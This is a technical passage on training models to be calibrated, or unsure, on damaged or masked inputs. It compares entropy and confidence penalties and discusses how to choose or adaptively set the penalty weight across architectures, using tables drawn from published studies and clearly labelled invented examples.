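| (0.001, 0.998, 0.001) | 0.02 | 6.17 | 0.002 |

The classifier penalty favours the calibrated output. PAPO's divergence and CPPO's loss both favour near-certainty in a different answer, though CPPO's loss improves little beyond the second row. PAPO's extra entropy term also favours near-certainty. If the mask happens to leave the relevant part visible, the model should keep its original answer, but both methods still push it away from that answer, as does a uniform target.

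This is a limitation only if the goal is calibrated doubt. PAPO and CPPO aim for accuracy on complete images, and both improved it. Neither paper measured calibration on masked images or tested whether the trained models respond that they can't see enough, so the gains in accuracy aren't evidence that these models would handle a missing image well.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, come closer to rewarding a model for expressing calibrated uncertainty. Their model answers each question ten times and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". A second model groups answers with the same meaning. The label "sure" is rewarded if the answer's group contains at least five of the ten answers, and "unsure" is rewarded if it contains fewer. A separate reward for correct answers stops the model from repeating one wrong answer.

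The questions in this experiment are about facts the model may not know, and none is missing a premise. The method also lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 68.4% to 61.7% on general-knowledge questions and from 37.1% to 21.7% on real search queries, if "unsure" counts as declining. Agreement among a model's answers does not guarantee that they are correct. GPT-4o mini gave the same wrong answer every time on 41 of van Buuren's questions.

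Rewards for handling missing premises can also penalize justified confidence. In the pizza problem, a third and a quarter of the pizza are whole numbers of slices only if the total is a multiple of 12. Few pizzas have 24 slices, so this one probably had 12, which leaves 3. A person might well answer "probably 3, assuming 12 slices". Tong and colleagues' reward deducts 0.3 points for that answer and gives 0.3 points for a bare refusal.

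## How should the weight of the penalty be chosen for a given architecture?

All of these training methods need a setting for how strongly the correction counts, usually a penalty weight λ. No published study gives a rule for adapting this weight to a new architecture. Most researchers try a few values and keep the one that does best on ordinary inputs, but that penalty can be too weak to have any effect. Developers have to search again for each new model, and the weight they choose depends heavily on what the search measures.

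### Why a weight doesn't carry over between tasks

The maximum entropy is ln 2 = 0.69 for sentiment classification with two labels, but 11.9 for question answering, where the model predicts the first and last words of an answer in a 384-token text. With the same weight λ, the entropy term can therefore contribute 17 times as much to the loss in question answering as in sentiment classification.

Dividing the entropy by its maximum puts both tasks on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a reasonable starting point, but gradients drive training, and they don't grow in proportion to the maximum. If the favoured answer has a probability of p and the other K − 1 answers share the rest equally, the entropy penalty pushes down the top logit with a strength of

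p(1 − p) × [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(K − 1)].

The number of answers appears only in the last term, which matters less as the model becomes more confident:

| Confidence | Push, 2 labels | Push, 384 positions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.097 | 1.525 | 15.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.222 | 1.173 | 5.3 |
| 0.94 | 0.155 | 0.491 | 3.2 |
| 0.998 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 2.0 |

The maximum entropy for a single choice among 384 positions is 8.6 times that for two labels. Dividing each penalty by its maximum still leaves the question-answering penalty almost twice as strong as the two-label penalty at 60% confidence, but less than a quarter as strong at 99.8%, so no single number corrects the difference at both confidence levels.

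The cross-entropy form of the penalty, H(u, p), hardly needs to be divided by log K. Its gradient with respect to the top logit is the top probability minus 1/K, which at 94% confidence is 0.44 for two labels and 0.94 for 384 positions. Dividing by log K would make the penalty too weak in question answering.

The size of a loss term can also be misleading, because adding a constant changes the loss without changing the training. For example, H(u, p) and KL(u ‖ p) have the same gradient, but when a model gives every label the same probability, H(u, p) is log K and KL(u ‖ p) is 0.

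A published λ is hard to interpret without knowing how the loss and optimiser were set up. At the same λ, training on ten fragments per intact text applies a stronger penalty than training on one, unless the loss averages over the fragments. Feng and colleagues used a λ of 0.001 with a separate optimiser for each term, so their value is of little help in choosing λ for an ordinary combined loss.

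### Weights that researchers tried and chose

| Study | Added term | Models | Values tried | Values chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinoda and colleagues | Entropy penalty on damaged SQuAD text | BERT, RoBERTa | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 | 0.01 for BERT with shuffled sentences |
| Kruengkrai and Yamagishi | Three forms of the penalty on claims | RoBERTa | 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Moon and colleagues | Cross-entropy form on texts reduced to keywords | BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT | | 0.001 for detecting foreign texts, 0.0001 for accuracy on new datasets |
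| Zhan and colleagues | Contrastive term | TextCNN, LSTM, DistilBERT, BERT | 0.05 to 1.2 for TextCNN | 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 and 1.2 |
| *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* | Divergence between outputs on full and masked images | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 and 7 billion parameters | 0.005 to 0.04 for the smaller model | 0.02 for both, with extra entropy terms for the larger |

The chosen values range from 0.0001 to 1.2, but the terms they multiply have different scales, so the rows aren't comparable. Comparisons within a study are more useful.

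Kruengkrai and Yamagishi used the same RoBERTa architecture throughout. These are the weights that did best on their development data:

| Penalty | CovidFact | FEVER | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact claims: minimise H(u, p) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Intact claims: maximise H(p) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Intact claims: Jeffreys form | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reduced claims: minimise H(u, p) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
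| Reduced claims: maximise H(p) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Reduced claims: Jeffreys form | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For reduced claims, the best weight for H(u, p) was ten times higher on CovidFact than on VitaminC. The architecture can't explain this difference. CovidFact has 3,263 training claims, compared with 121,700 for VitaminC, and the researchers trained on it in batches of 16 instead of 256. According to *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), settings such as the learning rate don't carry over between batch sizes without a correction.

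Chance may also play a part. CovidFact's development set is so small that a single claim changes accuracy by 0.24 points. Of the 18 chosen weights, 12 are either the lowest or the highest value tried, so better values may lie outside the range.

The image method has a much narrower range of useful weights. In a model with 3 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 47.9% without the extra term to 48.6% at a weight of 0.005, 49.3% at 0.01 and 49.9% at 0.02. At 0.04, training collapsed and accuracy fell to 34.4%. The best weight was half the one that made training collapse, so a search in steps of ten would probably have missed it.

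The safe limit also depended on the rest of the loss. Standard training for these models includes a term that keeps each one close to its original version. Without that term, the developers recommend a weight of about 0.01 and adding entropy terms to prevent collapse.

### Choosing by accuracy on ordinary inputs

Shinoda and colleagues chose each weight by F1 on intact SQuAD text. For BERT with shuffled sentences, this selected 0.01, the smallest value they tried. They found this weight too small to raise the model's entropy on shuffled paragraphs, so the experiment did not show how an effective penalty would affect BERT.

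Accuracy on intact text is a poor basis for choosing the weight, because a penalty on damaged text seldom improves it. If all the weights score about the same, the choice between them will be random. BERT's F1 on intact text was 88.0 or 88.1 whichever kind of damage was used in training, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.12. If a strong penalty lowers accuracy even slightly, choosing by accuracy will favour the weakest penalty.

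The second problem probably affected BERT. Shinoda and colleagues found that its F1 scores on intact and shuffled paragraphs were strongly correlated, and concluded that BERT couldn't tell the two apart. If so, a weight large enough to make BERT unsure about shuffled paragraphs would also make it unsure about ordinary ones, lowering F1. The search would then pick the smallest weight, and a developer who looked only at F1 would think the penalty was harmless.

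Choosing the weight that gives the highest entropy on damaged text is no safer. RoBERTa reached the maximum entropy on all four kinds of damage without losing accuracy on SQuAD, but its accuracy on Natural Questions collapsed. Calibration on ordinary inputs isn't a sufficient criterion either, since Wang and colleagues used ECE to choose focal loss, with poor results.

### Is the difference due to the architecture?

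Zhan and colleagues report the clearest case of a weight that suits one model and harms another. They trained TextCNN on film-review sentences with nine values of α, the weight of their contrastive term. These are five of them:

| α | Accuracy (%) | Fall in confidence without important words | Fall without unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 79.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 79.7 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
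| 0.30 | 78.1 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 75.4 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 1.20 | 71.6 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

With α = 1.2, the penalty weight used for BERT, TextCNN's accuracy was eight points lower than at its best setting. Its confidence also fell almost as much when unimportant words were missing as when important ones were, so the method no longer worked as intended. Choosing the weight only by how much confidence fell when important words were missing would have selected 1.2 for TextCNN.

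However, BERT also differs from TextCNN in its pretraining on a large body of text and its much lower learning rate. DistilBERT is a closer comparison because it is a smaller version of BERT, yet its α was only 0.15, about an eighth of BERT's. Most of this difference comes from the constant τ in the contrastive loss, which was 0.7 for BERT and 0.15 for DistilBERT. In the simplest case, the strength of the contrastive term depends on α/τ, which is 1.7 for BERT and 1.0 for DistilBERT.

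For TextCNN and the LSTM, α/τ is only 0.14, but their learning rate was 17 times higher. When α/τ is multiplied by the learning rate, the results for all four models are within a factor of 2.4 of one another. Four models are too few to establish a rule, particularly since Adam rescales the gradients, but the comparison shows how much of an apparent difference between architectures can come from other settings.

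Comparing BERT with RoBERTa is also a misleading way to judge the effect of architecture, because their layers are nearly the same and they differ mainly in how they were pretrained and how they split text into tokens. When the same penalty affects them differently, as it did with shuffled sentences, pretraining is a likelier explanation than architecture.

Moon and colleagues used the same weights for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. All three models became better at detecting foreign texts on all ten pairs of datasets. A small weight can therefore work for several pretrained models, although a different one might have suited each of them better. Purpose affected the choice of weight more than architecture did, as the weight of the confidence penalty was ten times smaller when the goal was accuracy on new datasets. Training took six to eight passes for BERT and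 ALBERT and twelve for RoBERTa.

A model's size is not a reliable guide to the right weight. A weight of 0.02 worked for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, but the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed unless the loss also contained the entropy terms. Although this suggests that larger models need smaller weights, the developers used 0.01 for Qwen3-VL, which has only 2 billion parameters.

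A study from another field suggests that the best weight can depend on the architecture, even when the task and data are the same. *Doppio* (2026) trained networks to estimate how much falling particles weigh, and varied the weight of one term in the loss. By one measure of error, the best value was 10 for a simple feed-forward network and 100 for two kinds of network that process sequences. By a second measure, the choice of value made little difference.

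Random seeds can produce differences as large as these effects. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments with shuffled sentences, RoBERTa's F1 on Natural Questions varied so much between seeds that two runs at the same weight would often differ by five points or more. None of these experiments isolated the effect of architecture, which would require sweeping the weight for several architectures with the same data, pretraining and number of updates, using several seeds for each.

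### Rules from other kinds of training

The closest thing to a portable rule comes from *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026), which trains networks to infer the hidden parameters of a simulation from its output. The method adds a second loss term and sets its weight from the sizes of both terms on the first batch:

λ = c × (size of the main loss)/(size of the added term).

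The constant c is the same for every architecture. Results were comparable across architectures, and the added term was about equally effective for any c between 1 and 16.

This rule doesn't help with a confidence penalty. A classifier with a new final layer starts out giving every label about the same probability, so its label loss and its entropy are both close to log K. Their ratio is therefore about 1 for any architecture, and the rule returns λ ≈ c. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi observed this starting point for the penalty terms in RoBERTa. If the penalty is instead KL(u ‖ p), it starts near 0 and the rule gives a very large weight, even though the gradient is the same as for H(u, p).

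Researchers have better rules for setting weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters a little at every step. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) finds the best learning rate and weight decay on a narrow network and carries them over to wider versions of the same architecture. But researchers still disagree, with some keeping the product of learning rate and weight decay constant and others keeping that product times the number of training steps constant, as *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) describes. The two rules conflict when larger models train for longer. A rule for confidence penalties will probably be harder to find, because their effect also depends on whether the network can tell damaged text from intact text.

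Language models trained by reinforcement learning often need an entropy bonus to keep them trying different solutions, and its weight is just as hard to set. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on easy and hard maths problems. A larger weight raised accuracy on the hard problems and lowered it on the easy ones, but at a weight of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both.

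### A procedure for the search

Without a rule, the safest approach is to repeat a small search for each combination of architecture, pretrained model and dataset. The following steps try to avoid the problems above:

1. **Fix everything else.** Choose the form of the penalty, the kind of damage, the number of damaged texts per intact one, the batch size and the optimiser. Changing any of these later means searching again.
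2. **Normalise.** Average each term over its examples. With the entropy form, divide by the maximum entropy.
3. **Compare gradients.** On a few batches, compute the gradient of each term separately, and start near the weight at which they have the same length. If the model is already very confident, the entropy form may need a huge weight to get there, and it makes more sense to switch to H(u, p).
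4. **Search on a log scale.** Try 0 and several weights a factor of three to ten apart, with at least three seeds each. If the best weight is at the edge of the range, extend the range.
5. **Measure more than accuracy.** Record accuracy and ECE on ordinary inputs, confidence and accuracy on damaged ones, and accuracy on at least one dataset from another source.
6. **Set limits before looking at the results.** Decide how much accuracy the penalty may cost, then choose among the weights that stay within the limit. Use separate data for the final test.

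The figures in the next table are invented. They describe a sentiment classifier that labels 70% of damaged reviews correctly at every penalty weight, so its confidence on those reviews should average 70%.

| λ | Accuracy, intact reviews (%) | ECE × 100, intact reviews | Confidence, damaged reviews (%) | Accuracy, another dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 4.5 | 95 | 84.0 |
| 0.01 | 92.1 | 4.4 | 94 | 84.1 |
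| 0.1 | 92.0 | 3.4 | 83 | 84.2 |
| 0.3 | 91.8 | 2.8 | 73 | 83.6 |
| 1 | 91.7 | 5.9 | 58 | 79.4 |
| 10 | 89.3 | 15.0 | 51 | 70.2 |

Choosing the weight by accuracy on intact reviews would give 0.01, which barely changes the model's confidence on damaged ones, and choosing it by lowest confidence on damaged reviews would give 10, which ruins the classifier.

The weights 0, 1 and 10 can be dropped because another weight is at least as good on every measure. The weight 0.1 beats or equals 0, and 0.3 beats both 1 and 10. Among the remaining weights, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, increasing the weight slightly lowers accuracy but brings confidence on damaged reviews closer to 70%.

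Suppose the developer will accept a loss of up to 0.5 points on intact reviews and one point on the other dataset. Three weights meet both limits, and 0.3 is the best of them because it leaves the model's confidence on damaged reviews only three points too high. A weight of 1 loses only 0.3 points on intact reviews, but it makes the model underconfident on damaged reviews and loses 4.6 points on the other dataset.

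Trying six weights with three seeds each takes 18 training runs, which is practical for a model the size of BERT but not for a large language model.

### Setting a level instead of a weight

A developer usually cares about the model's confidence, and λ controls it only indirectly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that when there is a definite requirement, training should use it directly. For a confidence penalty, one could require the average entropy on damaged inputs to equal a chosen level δ and let training adjust λ:

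λ ← λ + η(δ − H̄),

where H̄ is the current average entropy on damaged inputs and η is a step size. If the model is too confident, H̄ is below δ and the weight grows. If the model is too unsure, the weight shrinks.

Here is an invented example with two labels, δ = 0.55 and η = 0.2:

| Check | λ | Average entropy on damaged inputs | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | +0.090 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.25 | +0.060 |
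| 3 | 0.150 | 0.45 | +0.020 |
| 4 | 0.170 | 0.60 | −0.010 |
| 5 | 0.160 | 0.58 | −0.006 |
| 6 | 0.154 | 0.55 | 0 |

The step size still has to be chosen, but Ramirez and colleagues found this easier than choosing a weight. They trained a two-class classifier and required the average probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average close to 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes, 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight between 1 and 2.15. Adjusting the weight added about 5% to the training time in this experiment and less than 2% in another.

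In some problems, no fixed weight works. Suppose we want to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x at most 0.5. The solution is x = π/6. If we instead minimise cos x + λ sin x, the answer is x = π/2 for any λ below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for any λ above 1, which lowers sin x much further than necessary.

A penalty on damaged texts can also be all-or-nothing. Because these texts had no labels to counteract it, the penalty drove entropy to its maximum in nearly all of Shinoda and colleagues' experiments. A larger λ makes the model reach that maximum sooner but doesn't determine the final entropy.

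For the same reason, the requirement should set an exact entropy level rather than a minimum. With a minimum, λ can't go below zero, so the penalty can push the entropy far above δ before it fades, and nothing then brings the entropy back down. With an exact level, λ can become negative, which rewards confidence until the entropy returns to δ. Pereyra and colleagues' penalty with a threshold is a simpler option, since it switches off once a text's entropy is high enough.

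The level δ should reflect how much evidence the damaged texts still contain. One way to estimate this is to train a separate model on damaged texts with their original labels and measure its average loss on new damaged texts. For a calibrated model, this loss equals the average entropy of its outputs. If the separate model is overconfident, its loss will be higher than an ideal model's entropy, so δ will make the classifier somewhat too unsure. Texts from input reduction are unsuitable here because they can reveal the first model's answer. If the separate model is well calibrated, training the classifier on labelled damaged texts may work better than any penalty.

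A model could also meet the target for average confidence by being certain about half of the damaged texts and undecided about the rest, regardless of which ones justify certainty. The developer should therefore still check calibration on damaged inputs.

A target level is easier to transfer between architectures than a weight, because it describes the result and doesn't depend on the scale of the gradients. A level of δ = 0.55 means the same for TextCNN and BERT if the task and the damage are the same. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to language models, setting the target to a fraction of each model's initial entropy. They raise the weight by a fixed step when entropy is below the target and lower it when entropy is above. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 51.1% on four sets of maths problems, compared with 43.9% without entropy control and 50.1% with the best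 other method they tested.

Adjusting the weight doesn't always improve accuracy. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) found that constant and adjusted weights gave similar scores, but with the constant weight, entropy rose sharply and responses became longer and more repetitive. Both studies control entropy on ordinary inputs, and neither tests whether the method makes a model appropriately unsure when words are missing.

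Tracking the adjusted weight can also reveal a failure that a search by accuracy would miss. As Ramirez and colleagues note, a weight that never stops growing often means the model can't meet the requirement. If BERT can't tell shuffled paragraphs from ordinary ones, requiring it to be unsure about the shuffled ones would have driven λ up while F1 on SQuAD fell. The developer would have seen that the penalty was unsuitable for that model, whereas the search settled on 0.01 and showed no sign of a problem.

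Small batches give noisy estimates of the average entropy, so λ can swing back and forth, and damping the swings adds more settings to tune. A model can also meet the requirement on its training texts but miss it on new ones. Ramirez and colleagues recommend an ordinary penalty when there is no clear threshold and the aim is only to discourage something. A fact-checking service that publishes every verdict above 80% confidence does have a threshold, so it could require that confidence rarely exceed 80% on claims missing their key word. Training would need a smooth substitute for the number of claims above 80%, such as the average amount by which confidence exceeds 80%.
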